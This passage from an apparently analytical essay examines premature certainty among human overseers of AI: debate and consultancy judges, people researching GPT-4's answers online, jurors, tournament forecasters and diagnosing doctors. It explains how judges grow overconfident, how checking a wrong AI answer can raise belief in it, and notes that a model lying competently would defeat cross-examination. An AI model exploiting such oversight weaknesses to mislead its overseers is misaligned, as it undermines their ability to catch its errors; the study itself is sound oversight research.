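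That comparison was not entirely fair. The researchers ran all the consultancies first, then invited 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully chosen. But before the sessions began, the two sets of judgments were about equally accurate (63% and 61%) and equally well calibrated, so the choice of judges probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Practice can't explain Carro and colleagues' result, because none of their participants judged twice.

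In the New York study, the calibration error of the final judgments was 0.11 for debates between people and 0.17 for consultancies with people. Judges of those consultancies were overconfident at confidence levels both below and above 90%. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much less persuasive than people when defending a wrong answer, and judges were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). That result is from 2023 and is weak evidence about the models that overseers face now.

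### How much the confidence is worth

Even overconfident judges give useful information when they report their confidence. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges were right 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more, and about 56% of the time otherwise. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people who read finished debates were right 94% of the time above a confidence cutoff of 75%, and about 77% of the time below it. Anyone deciding which verdicts to check again would do much better with these ratings than without them.

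The judges' confidence figures are hard to take at face value, because they scored worse than a single fixed figure would have. If the New York judges had picked the same answers but always reported 84% confidence, the overall accuracy in human debates, each right answer would have scored −0.25 under the logarithmic rule and each wrong one −2.64, for an average of −0.63. Their actual average was −0.89. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of the gap, but adding back 0.05 for every round only raises the average to about −0.76. The judges did worse in the same comparison in all four settings.

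| Setting | Sessions | Judges right | Judges' average score, with the charge for rounds added back | Score for the same answers at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.76 | −0.63 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | −1.01 | −0.76 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | −1.04 | −0.83 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | −0.95 | −0.72 |

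These judges lost more through miscalibration than they gained by telling easy cases from hard ones, although varying confidence this way should score better than reporting the same confidence every time. Extreme credences are a likely reason. Reporting 99% instead of 84% adds 0.24 to the score when the answer is right and subtracts 4.0 when it is wrong, so it raises the average score only if the judge is right at least 94% of the time. Reporting 95% instead of 84% helps only if the judge is right more than about 90% of the time, and the judges who reported confidence that high in human debates were right 88% of the time.

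The comparison favors a judge who always reports the same confidence, because that judge would have to know the overall accuracy in advance. But a rough guess would be enough, since reporting 75% throughout the human debates would have scored −0.67.

The COVID-19 judges would also have scored better by reporting the same confidence every time. After debates, 70% of their answers were right, and always reporting 70% would have given a Brier score of 0.21 instead of 0.231. For consultancies, always reporting 60% would have given 0.24 instead of 0.335. The confidence scale may explain some of this gap. Judges could report a confidence of 30 out of 100 in their answer, although a guess between true and false is right half the time. Such a low rating worsens the Brier score considerably when the answer is right.

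### Debates that ended too soon

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. In 25% of the mistaken debates, the judge had stopped after a single round. In another 8%, the judge had switched sides and stopped at once, before the debaters could answer whatever had changed the judge's mind. The percentages fit a total of 24 mistaken debates, so these were about six and two debates, respectively. Judges of consultancies made the same two errors less often, in 8% and 4% of the mistaken sessions.

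Those eight debates are about 5% of the 154 debates between people. This is a minimum rate of premature closure, because the researchers labelled only the debates that ended badly. They didn't count judges who stopped far too early but guessed right, as the judge in the Venus debate did with GPT-4.

The percentages can't establish that stopping after one round causes mistakes without the matching figure for correct verdicts. About 130 debates ended correctly. If a quarter of those also ended after one round, stopping early did no detectable harm. If only 5% did, one-round debates went wrong about half the time, and stopping early was very harmful. The researchers also knew each verdict was wrong before they labelled it, and knowing the outcome makes a decision to stop look hastier.

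Nor were all six judges necessarily certain when they stopped. The one who ended a debate at 70% confidence is presumably among them.

Many mistakes had more to do with the debaters than with the judge. In 46% of the mistaken New York debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues attributed 67% of the mistaken debates in their experiment to poor choices of quotation by the correct side. A judge who never sees the decisive quotation can weigh everything else correctly and still become highly confident in the wrong answer. A wise judge would allow for the possibility that a debater has missed something, but failing to do so is a subtler mistake than jumping to a conclusion. In 38% of the mistaken New York debates, however, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side.

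### Certain before the evidence allowed it

The error rate among confident judges does not show how many of them became confident too early. Suppose that two-thirds of the New York judgments made with at least 95% confidence rested on evidence that justified 97%, and the other third on evidence that justified only 70%. Overall accuracy would be 88%, the same as if the evidence had justified exactly 88% for every judgment. A third of the judgments would be badly premature in the first case, and all of them would be slightly premature in the second. The published accuracy is consistent with both cases, which call for different remedies.

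To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know when each judge became certain. Three of the experiments recorded confidence only with the final answer, or only before and after the session. A judge who became certain after the opening statements therefore looks the same in those experiments' results as one who became certain in the last round.

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges rated their confidence before the debate began. The published switching rates imply that judges with an initial rating of 70 or more were right about 70% of the time before a debate and 71% after it. For judges with ratings between 40 and 70, accuracy rose from about 56% to 67%. Some confident judges did change their minds, but about as many switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Carro and colleagues likewise found that judges who began with low confidence gained more from debate, though the difference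 was only about four points and could easily be due to chance. These initial ratings reflect what judges already thought about the subject, so they don't measure certainty that develops during a debate.

Only Michael and colleagues recorded judges' credences on every turn. Their calibration curves use all of these credences, so the overconfidence they found between 90% and 100% includes judgments made partway through a session. But the curves pool a 96% given after the opening statements with one given after five rounds. They also give more weight to long sessions, since a judge who stays at 95% for four turns counts four times.

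The researchers released a dataset from these sessions. If it preserves the credences from each turn, an analyst could use it to make a first estimate of how often judges become certain too early. The analyst could find when each judge first reached 95% for either answer, group the sessions by the round in which that happened, and compare each group's accuracy with 95%. If judges who reached 95% on the opening statements were right 75% of the time, and those who reached it later were right 95% of the time, most of the overconfidence would come from judges who became sure during the opening statements.

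Reversals would be harder to study than accuracy, because a judge who reaches 95% and ends the session gives no later credences to check. The scoring rule encouraged judges to stop at that point, and those who continued were probably the ones with doubts. An experimenter could avoid this problem by asking every judge to read another round after giving a verdict.

There might also be too few debates to detect overconfidence unless it is large. Suppose judges reached 95% confidence in the first round of 40 of the 154 human debates. Well-calibrated judges would average two errors or fewer in those 40. If the actual judges were right 85% of the time, they would make six errors, and well-calibrated judges would make at least that many by chance only about 1% of the time. If they were right 90% of the time, they would make four errors, and well-calibrated judges would make at least that many about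 14% of the time.

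## Does further evidence correct an early opinion?

Further evidence does not reliably correct an early opinion, and people who search for it themselves can become more confident in a wrong answer. In the most direct test with an AI system, the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 people checked GPT-4's answers by searching the web.

### Twenty minutes of research

The participants were freelancers in the UK who each worked through 48 hard questions over several weeks and were paid at least $840. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers worded the questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine.

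Participants gave a credence before they saw GPT-4's answer, again after they read the answer and its reasoning, and a third time after about 20 minutes of online research without any other AI. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. About half of the participants also received six AI-written suggestions for what to look up.

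Doing research raised people's confidence in the AI's answer even when the answer was wrong, though over the whole process confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. For people without the suggestions, the published averages imply that the odds on the AI's answer multiplied by about 7 from the first credence to the last when the answer was right, and by about 3.5 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would have finished at about 88% on a right answer and 78% on a wrong one.

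A credence of 78% is not extreme, and it is close to the 75% that the AI's record alone would justify, so some of the rise may have been people moving toward that figure. If right and wrong answers looked equally convincing at first, the averages imply that a typical participant's credence was about 69% after reading the answer, which was slightly too cautious.

Even so, good research should have lowered confidence in the wrong answers. When a person follows Bayes' rule, new evidence lowers the log-odds of a false answer on average, because evidence against an answer turns up more often when the answer is false. In this experiment, those log-odds rose. But the AI was wrong on only 12 questions, so two or three unusually misleading ones could have changed the average a lot.

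Final accuracy was 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer the AI gave. But the ten people Recchia and colleagues recruited to do the research without seeing the AI's answers did no better, averaging 73%. Suppose that the AI and an unaided researcher make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 62% of questions and be right on 89% of those. When they disagree, each is about equally likely to be right. Someone who knew only the two answers could not beat 75% accuracy by combining them, but would know which questions to be unsure about. The participants who researched after reading the AI's answer mostly lost this benefit.

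### When finding no contradiction is good evidence

Participants also explained their reasoning, and many said they had become more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. One, who was wrong, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and felt able to answer with 100% confidence. Another wrote that the research had not helped much, so they had no choice but to lean towards the AI, which they said was usually right.

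A person who looks for a contradiction and finds none can reasonably lean towards the AI, but finding nothing is usually not a good reason to become more confident. Whether it is depends on the probability, c, that the search would have found a contradiction if the AI was wrong. If f is the probability of finding an apparent contradiction when the AI is right, finding nothing multiplies the odds on the AI's answer by (1 − f)/(1 − c). If c and f are equal, the odds don't change.

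The table shows what a person who starts at 75% should believe after an empty search, assuming that f is zero.

| Chance that the search would expose a wrong answer | Odds multiplied by | Credence after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 77% |
| 50% | 2 | 86% |
| 84% | 6.3 | 95% |
| 97% | 33 | 99% |

Finding no errors justifies extreme confidence only if the search would have caught more than four in five errors. False alarms weaken this evidence further. If a search finds apparent contradictions for 50% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, finding none should raise a person's confidence only from 75% to 78%.

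Some of the questions resembled the case in the bottom row. One was which of two Lojban sentences, differing in a single word, meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 translated that word as "cry" in one sentence and "scream" in the other. If it had swapped the two meanings, a dictionary would show this within a minute, so a person who checked and found no conflict could be very confident.

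A question about hearsay is harder to check this way. The AI might describe several exceptions to the hearsay rule accurately and then apply one that does not fit the case. Every page about those exceptions would match the AI's description, and a person who had never heard of the requirement the case fails to meet would not know to search for it. Further searches would not help much if they all missed that requirement, because together they would provide no more evidence than one. Three searches that found nothing would multiply the odds that the answer is right by eight only if they were independent and each caught half of all errors.

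The instructions may have encouraged this mistake at first. Recchia and colleagues told the first 67 participants to spend any remaining time checking specific claims in the AI's answer. Most claims in a wrong answer can be true, so checking them tends to lead people to agree with it. The researchers dropped this instruction for the other 39 participants and paid them $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in the wrong answers still rose during research.

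The AI's suggestions for what to look up were not much help. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was still only 55% for suggestions the AI had marked as high priority.

Searching can also do harm by turning up bad evidence. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that searching for false news stories raised belief in them by about 20%, mainly among people whose search engines returned low-quality sources. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports 3,006 participants and consistent results across repeat experiments. These people did not have to misread anything to become more confident, because the pages they found were misleading. Aslett and colleagues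 also found that searching raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, so it did not make every judgment worse.

### Longer conversations and lower accuracy

In an earlier experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question a language model answered hard questions more accurately than either the model alone or people working alone. This seemed to show that people could supervise a model simply by talking to it. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

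Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found little sign of such correction on factual exam questions. In 399 attempts, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and people who sent no messages did best. In their longer account, they report a replication with a stronger model, in which the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 messages and the odds fell by 15% per message.

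People spend longest on the questions they find hard, as do judges who decide for themselves when to stop. The longest conversations can therefore have the lowest accuracy even if the extra messages help, so this pattern doesn't show that talking to the model made people worse.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy can outperform either the person or the model alone without anyone detecting an error in the model's reasoning, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

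Bowman and colleagues' other task supports this explanation. People answered questions about long stories under a five-minute limit that kept them from reading the whole text, so hardly anyone could have known the answer beforehand. They sent an average of 4.5 messages whether they were right or wrong. If long conversations themselves reduced accuracy, they probably would have done so here too. But the two tasks differ in other ways, and only an experiment that assigned conversation lengths at random could measure the effect of the extra messages.

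### Reading new evidence in favour of the leader

Jurors can misread evidence even though they can't choose it. The American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes two experiments in which Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo looked for such misreading. In one, 126 students read about a mock civil case and 122 read about a criminal one. In the other, the readers were 148 people from a Wisconsin courthouse's jury pool.

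Everyone first watched the state's official video for jurors, which warned them against hasty conclusions. They then read the background, the opening arguments and a series of witness statements. After each piece of evidence, they marked which side it favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards and how confident they were that this verdict would win in the end.

Three-quarters of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors distorted the evidence at least a little towards whichever side they currently favoured. The prospective jurors' distortion was about twice as large. In both groups, people who were more confident in the side they favoured distorted new evidence more. Carlson and Russo suspect that the prospective jurors arrived with firmer beliefs, which made them confident earlier.

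The percentages are less striking than they seem, because if people's ratings varied at random, about half would tilt towards the leader. The link with confidence is more worrying because it means the distortion can reinforce itself.

Even a constant distortion builds up quickly. Suppose a juror is 60% confident that the plaintiff is right, then reads seven statements that favour neither side. If the juror treats each statement as 1.5 times as likely when the plaintiff is right, the juror's confidence will rise to 96% without any real evidence.

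Strong evidence can still correct this juror. A statement that favours the defendant by 3 to 1 will seem to favour the defendant by only 2 to 1, so the juror moves in the right direction but not far enough. A weak statement that favours the defendant by 1.2 to 1 will seem to favour the plaintiff by 1.25 to 1, so evidence for the defendant makes the juror more confident in the plaintiff. A long series of weak statements can therefore strengthen an opinion that one strong statement would have changed.

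The experiments can't show how much of this happens in an ordinary trial. Jurors don't normally have to say which side is ahead after every witness, and saying so may itself strengthen the preference. The participants also read statements, with no cross-examination and no other jurors to disagree with them.

### What real jurors remember

For *The Timing of Opinion Formation by Jurors in Civil Cases*, Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues (2000) asked 1,385 jurors from 172 Arizona trials when they had formed, changed and settled their opinions. Waters and Hans (2009) report in *A Jury of One* that 46% of these jurors said they made up their minds during deliberation, far more than at any other stage. Jurors with more education started leaning towards a side earlier than others, but changed their minds more often and decided later.

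Waters and Hans later studied felony trials, using questionnaires from 3,497 jurors in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Only 9% of the jurors remembered leaning towards a side during the opening statements. Another 53% began to lean during the evidence, and 20% during deliberation. About 62% changed their minds at least once, most often during deliberation (24% of all jurors) or the prosecution's evidence (18%).

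A change of mind was not necessarily a correction, since nobody knows which of these defendants were guilty. Some jurors may also have gone along with the others without being persuaded. In 38% of juries, at least one juror would privately have reached a different verdict from the group. Over 40% of the dissenters who went along with the majority reported changing their minds during deliberation, compared with about 25% of other jurors. Although individual jurors changed their minds, the group seldom did. When a large majority favoured conviction on the first vote, the jury convicted 89% of the time.

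Jurors' memories are also a poor guide to when they became certain. They answered after the verdict, when they knew the outcome, and they had been supposed to keep an open mind during the trial. A juror who decided during the opening statements might be reluctant to admit it or might not remember. The felony questionnaire omitted the question of when jurors made up their minds because the project's advisers feared that the answers might lead to challenges to verdicts.

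Memory also can't reveal the distortion that Carlson and Russo measured, since a juror who misreads a witness in favour of the plaintiff will remember that witness as helpful to the plaintiff. The two kinds of study are therefore compatible. Jurors may interpret most of the evidence in favour of the side they currently prefer and still switch when the evidence against it is strong enough.

Films of deliberations don't rely on jurors' memories. Shari Diamond, who studied recordings of 50 Arizona civil juries, told lawyers that the idea that jurors make up their minds before deliberating is a misconception, according to ABA Journal's *A Peek into the Jury Room*. A film can show jurors arguing and revising what they say, but it can't show how confident each of them was beforehand.

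Jurors in death penalty cases are an exception. They first decide guilt, then hear separate evidence and instructions before deciding the sentence. Bowers, Sandys and Steiner (1998), in *Foreclosed Impartiality in Capital Sentencing*, drew on interviews with 916 such jurors in eleven states. Many had chosen a punishment before the sentencing stage began, and most of those were "absolutely convinced" and kept to their choice for the rest of the trial. Williams (2021), in *Empirical Studies Summaries*, reports that almost half thought they already knew the right punishment.

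These interviews also rely on memory, so memory alone is unlikely to explain why capital jurors seem so much more fixed than other jurors. A better explanation is that they had to decide whether someone deserved to die, which is partly a moral question. Bowers and colleagues found that courts had failed to exclude many jurors who were predisposed towards the death penalty. Evidence about a defendant's childhood can do little to change the mind of a juror who thinks every murderer should be executed.

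### Who chooses the evidence

Felony jurors and the people checking GPT-4 both received new information after forming an opinion, but only the people checking GPT-4 decided what to search for and when to stop, and they did so knowing the AI's answer. A juror who favours the prosecution still has to hear the defence's witnesses, and a judge in a two-sided debate hears from an opponent motivated to find the weak point in an argument. This may be why debate improved accuracy in the experiments with human judges while research on a single AI answer did not. Hearing the other side isn't always enough to correct an early opinion, as shown by the capital jurors and by the COVID-19 judges who began with high confidence and were no more accurate after a debate.

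People can sometimes find the weak point themselves. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, which also tested the effect of showing people arguments for both answers, 192 participants each questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems. The model's usual answer to one of the problems was wrong, but participants reached the right answer to that problem 72 times. In 20 of those cases, the model happened to argue for the right answer. In 40 others, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways, or did both. Contradictions help because they are hard to read as support for the answer. The method would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or lied competently.

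It remains unclear whether the people who researched GPT-4's answers found one-sided evidence or misread balanced evidence. Recchia and colleagues had their participants record their screens, so an experimenter could show the pages that one person found to a second person who had not seen the AI's answer. If the second person became equally confident in the wrong answer, the pages would be the cause, and overseers would need better ways to search. If the second person stayed near 50%, the cause would be how the first person read the pages, and better searching would do little to help.

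## What do forecasters' records show about forecasts near 0% and 100%?

Even good forecasters are too sure of forecasts near 0% and 100%. Among almost half a million forecasts about world events, outcomes that people called certain happened only 84% of the time, and extreme forecasts did worst when people made them early. Unlike most studies of jurors and AI judges, these records contain many dated probabilities from people who kept hearing new evidence, on questions whose answers eventually became known.

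### Long odds and sure things

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran experiments on people who felt almost certain of an answer. They asked people for the odds that their answers were right and compared those odds with how often they were right. People who gave very high odds were wrong far more often than those odds implied.

Odds can distinguish between levels of near-certainty because they have no upper limit. On a scale of whole percentages, someone who would bet at 1,000 to 1 and someone who would bet at 100,000 to 1 will both enter 100%, although the first expects a hundred times as many mistakes. A few mistakes in a hundred such answers are enough to show that either person is too sure.

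According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15% of the events that experts in Philip Tetlock's forecasting project called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of their sure things did not. The project ran for almost 20 years and became the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. It collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism, according to a review of the book's sequel, *Superforecasting*. As Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, each expert rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. One question might be whether a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election.

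The coarse scale explains some of these errors. An expert who rounds to the nearest whole number will rate anything above 95% as a 10, and so can be wrong about one sure thing in twenty without being overconfident. But these experts were wrong at least five times that often. The 15% is weaker evidence of overconfidence, because "nearly impossible" may include ratings of 1, which stand for anything from 5% to 15%. The experts still did better than guessing. If the three outcomes were about equally common, a person who picked sure things at random would have been wrong two-thirds of the time.

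*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. The figure was over 20 points for long-term forecasts in their own field and about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside it. The experts had no rewards for accuracy, no training in probability and no quick, clear feedback. When they learned they had been badly wrong, many said they had nearly been right.

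### Certain in the first week

Moore and colleagues gave forecasters much of what those experts had lacked. The researchers were part of the Good Judgment Project, a team that included Tetlock and competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. Volunteers could change their forecasts at any time. The project calculated a Brier score for every day that a question was open, so a mistaken forecast counted against the forecaster each day until they changed it.

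Overall, these forecasters were very well calibrated. On average they were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and it happened 63.3% of the time. They did much worse at the top of the scale. Events they put at 95% happened 90% of the time, and events they put at 100% happened only 84% of the time.

Forecasts of 100% made up 7.8% of the total, or about 38,600. Roughly 6,200 of them were wrong, too many for rounding to explain, and about 84% were right. That percentage is less precise than it would be with 38,600 independent forecasts, because the forecasts covered only 344 questions and one surprising election could have made hundreds of people wrong at once.

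Moore and colleagues also sorted the forecasts by how much of the question's open period had passed. Forecasts above 95% were generally no more accurate than those between 86% and 95%, and they were especially inaccurate early in that period. This is the most direct evidence that people become certain before the evidence justifies it. Nobody has yet sorted the judgments of AI debate judges by time in this way.

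The tournament may make the pattern stronger than it would be in a debate, where the passage of time alone doesn't make the answer clearer. The agency rejected questions as too easy if their outcome seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely, so hardly anyone could have had good grounds for 99% confidence on the first day. Later, forecasters could be more confident simply because little time remained before the deadline. One question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011, and a person who answered "no" with 99% confidence on 29 September needed to know little except the date.

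Some early certainty may also have been a gamble. Moore and colleagues suggest that these forecasters were "swinging for the fences", and a leaderboard gave them a reason to. If a forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely, entering 100% gives a worse Brier score on average than entering 80% (0.20 against 0.16), but a better one four times out of five. That could appeal to someone in the middle of the rankings. But over the 65 questions that the average person answered, regularly gambling like this would usually lower their rank.

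The Brier score also penalizes confident errors much less than the logarithmic rule used for the New York debate judges. Someone who is right 84% of the time scores 0.160 if they always enter 100% and 0.134 if they always enter 84%.

### Do small steps make forecasts accurate?

The poor record of early leaps to certainty might suggest that people should change their minds a little at a time. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how 515 forecasters from the same project revised their forecasts over four years. The average person made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points when revising. Superforecasters, the top 2% of each year's forecasters, later made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points.

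The researchers randomly split each person's questions into halves and measured the person's revisions on one half and accuracy on the other. They then divided people at the median by how often they revised and, separately, by how far they moved their forecasts. The Brier scores below run from 0 to 2, twice the range used earlier. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't.

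| Typical revisions | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and rare | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small and rare | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

But people who revised in small steps were already more accurate on their first forecasts, before they had revised anything. By their last forecasts, this advantage had shrunk to about a third. Frequent revisers had no advantage on their first forecasts but a large one on their last. They also logged in more often and opened more news links, so they were probably more accurate because they kept finding new information.

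Small steps seem to be mostly a sign of a good first forecast. Suppose the evidence eventually shows that an event is 5% likely. A forecaster who began at 20% has to move 15 points, and one who began at 70% has to move 65. If the second forecaster copied the small steps of the best forecasters and moved only 15 points, they would finish at 55%.

Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with smaller or larger revisions. Smaller revisions made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while revisions 20% to 30% larger made them 0.3% better. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones. Yet on Augenblick and Rabin's movement test, forecasters on average moved their forecasts too much. Both results can be true because a person can revise a forecast back and forth too much and still finish too far from the answer.

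The best evidence that small revisions improve accuracy comes from training that the project assigned at random. Trained forecasters were more accurate and made revisions about 12% smaller. The researchers estimate that smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the benefit, with a margin of error from 9% to 55%. But the project did not assign the size of revisions, and the training also taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, which would improve their first forecasts and leave them with less to correct. Atanasov and colleagues warn that simply advising people to make small revisions would probably not help.

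The finding is also less relevant to premature certainty than it seems. The tournament would have counted the Venus judge's move from 50% to 99% as a first forecast, so there would have been no revision to measure. Measuring revisions in percentage points rather than log-odds also makes changes near 0% and 100% look smaller than they are.

Political news usually arrives gradually, too. Atanasov and colleagues expect large revisions to be more appropriate where a few events settle the matter, as in clinical trials. Debates can also be settled this way. If one side produces a passage that plainly refutes the other, the judge should make a large revision at once.

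Forecasters who re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate than others, which fits the idea that people stick with their first opinions. The link was weak, and it disappeared when the researchers took intelligence and political knowledge into account.

### Why a crowd can be too timid when its members are too bold

Despite this overconfidence, moving the average of many people's forecasts away from 50%, closer to 0% or 100%, usually improves it. Forecasters call this extremizing. Moore and colleagues cite two papers from the same project that support it, by Baron and colleagues and by Satopää and colleagues (both 2014).

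Suppose three people each have a separate piece of evidence about a claim that starts at 50%. Each piece favours the right answer by 3 to 1, so each person should be 75% confident. All three overreact and report 85%.

| Whose forecast | Stated confidence | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 85% | 75% |
| The average, when all three agree | 85% | 96% |
| The average, when two disagree with one | 62% | 75% |

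Each person is overconfident by ten points, but their average is underconfident by more than ten. When all three agree, their combined evidence is 27 to 1, but averaging their forecasts gives only a typical member's view and doesn't combine the evidence. A sensible person also forecasts less confidently when they know they are missing information, and that caution remains in the average even when someone else in the group has the information.

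Random error adds to the problem by pulling the average forecast towards the middle, even if everyone's typical answer is right. If the evidence warrants 98%, a careless person can enter a number 20 points too low but not one more than 2 points too high.

A common way to extremize is to multiply the log-odds of the average by a constant. Multiplying by 2, which squares the odds, turns the 85% in this example into 97% and the 62% into 72%, both close to how often the crowd is right.

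The same adjustment does harm when people share their evidence. If the three have all read the same 3-to-1 evidence, they will all report 85% when they should report 75%, and extremizing will raise the result to 97%. Satopää and colleagues' method accounts for how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Judges of a single AI debate share nearly all their information because they read the same transcript. If ten of them report 85%, that may be good evidence that the transcript is persuasive, but it doesn't justify 99% confidence in the answer.

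### The gold medal that was 2.3% likely

Some recent forecasts about AI gave very low probabilities to events that then happened. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, who made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the forecasts for the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers.

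In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three standard tests.

| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
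| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Only the 2.3% forecast counts as extreme, and a single miss is weak evidence of overconfidence. The four results were far from independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would have been wrong about all of them. The four misses are therefore closer to one large mistake. Treating the results as independent would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts', which would overstate how unlikely the four misses were.

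Extremizing would have made that mistake much worse. Squaring the odds turns 2.3% into about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,800. The superforecasters had exchanged arguments and probably relied on many of the same past trends, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

The four AI questions are also the weakest part of the record. Many of the other questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and a formula that predicted no change did at least as well as individual forecasters. On green technology, the forecasters made the opposite error and expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

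Later forecasts of AI progress also tended to be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast close to the result on four benchmarks, though 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking skills. These are forecasts of scores rather than probabilities near 0% or 100%, so they show which way people erred but not whether they were too certain.

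In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. A year later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). An analyst could now check which groups most often gave answers below 5%. But all 1,357 answers concern a single outcome, so they can't establish how often such forecasts fail in general.

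### What carries over to overseers

Like the tournament forecasters, the New York debate judges had a proper scoring rule, feedback and a leaderboard. In debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time, which is close to the forecasters' record. Both groups were too certain to a similar degree, even though reading arguments about a short story is very different from predicting an election.

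Most overseers work in conditions more like those of Tetlock's experts, in that they rate an output and seldom learn whether they were right. Their certainty may therefore be less reliable than the forecasters', but the tournament can't show by how much. Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that regular feedback kept their forecasters well calibrated. But calibration was good from the start, and forecasters with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. An hour of training reduced overconfidence, though the researchers could not tell which part of the training worked.

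The forecasters may have been careful because they knew someone would score them, or because the tournament attracted careful people. Many volunteers spent several hours a week on their forecasts for $150 to $250 a year. An experiment could separate these explanations by promising one group of overseers a score at the end, giving a second the answers as they went along, and giving a third neither.

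Oversight matters most on questions that no person can answer reliably, which are also the questions where feedback is hardest to provide. A second opinion on how strong the evidence is might substitute for feedback. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, so an analyst could compare an overseer's estimate of 99% with an AI forecaster's estimate from the same transcript. Alexander adds that researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends to other kinds of question. An AI forecaster might also be misled by the same argument as the overseer.

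Forecasters can't close a question just because they feel sure. News keeps arriving until the deadline, so someone who was too certain in the first week can enter a better number in the second, and daily scoring encourages them to do so. A debate judge who reaches 99% after the opening statements, by contrast, can end the session, and that 99% becomes part of the oversight signal.

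## What does premature closure in medical diagnosis show?

When doctors get a diagnosis wrong, they have often stopped considering alternatives too early. But nobody knows how often doctors stop too early across all diagnoses, including the correct ones. An experiment has tried to measure premature closure directly, and trials have examined how doctors' confidence changes when an AI system advises them.

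### From first hypothesis to diagnosis

*The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* (Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie, 2023) describes how doctors usually diagnose patients. The doctor hears the patient's complaint, asks about their history, examines them and orders tests. The doctor chooses questions and tests that could support one diagnosis or rule out others, so an early hypothesis affects which evidence turns up later. The doctor stops when they feel they know enough. Premature closure occurs when they feel this before ruling out other plausible causes.

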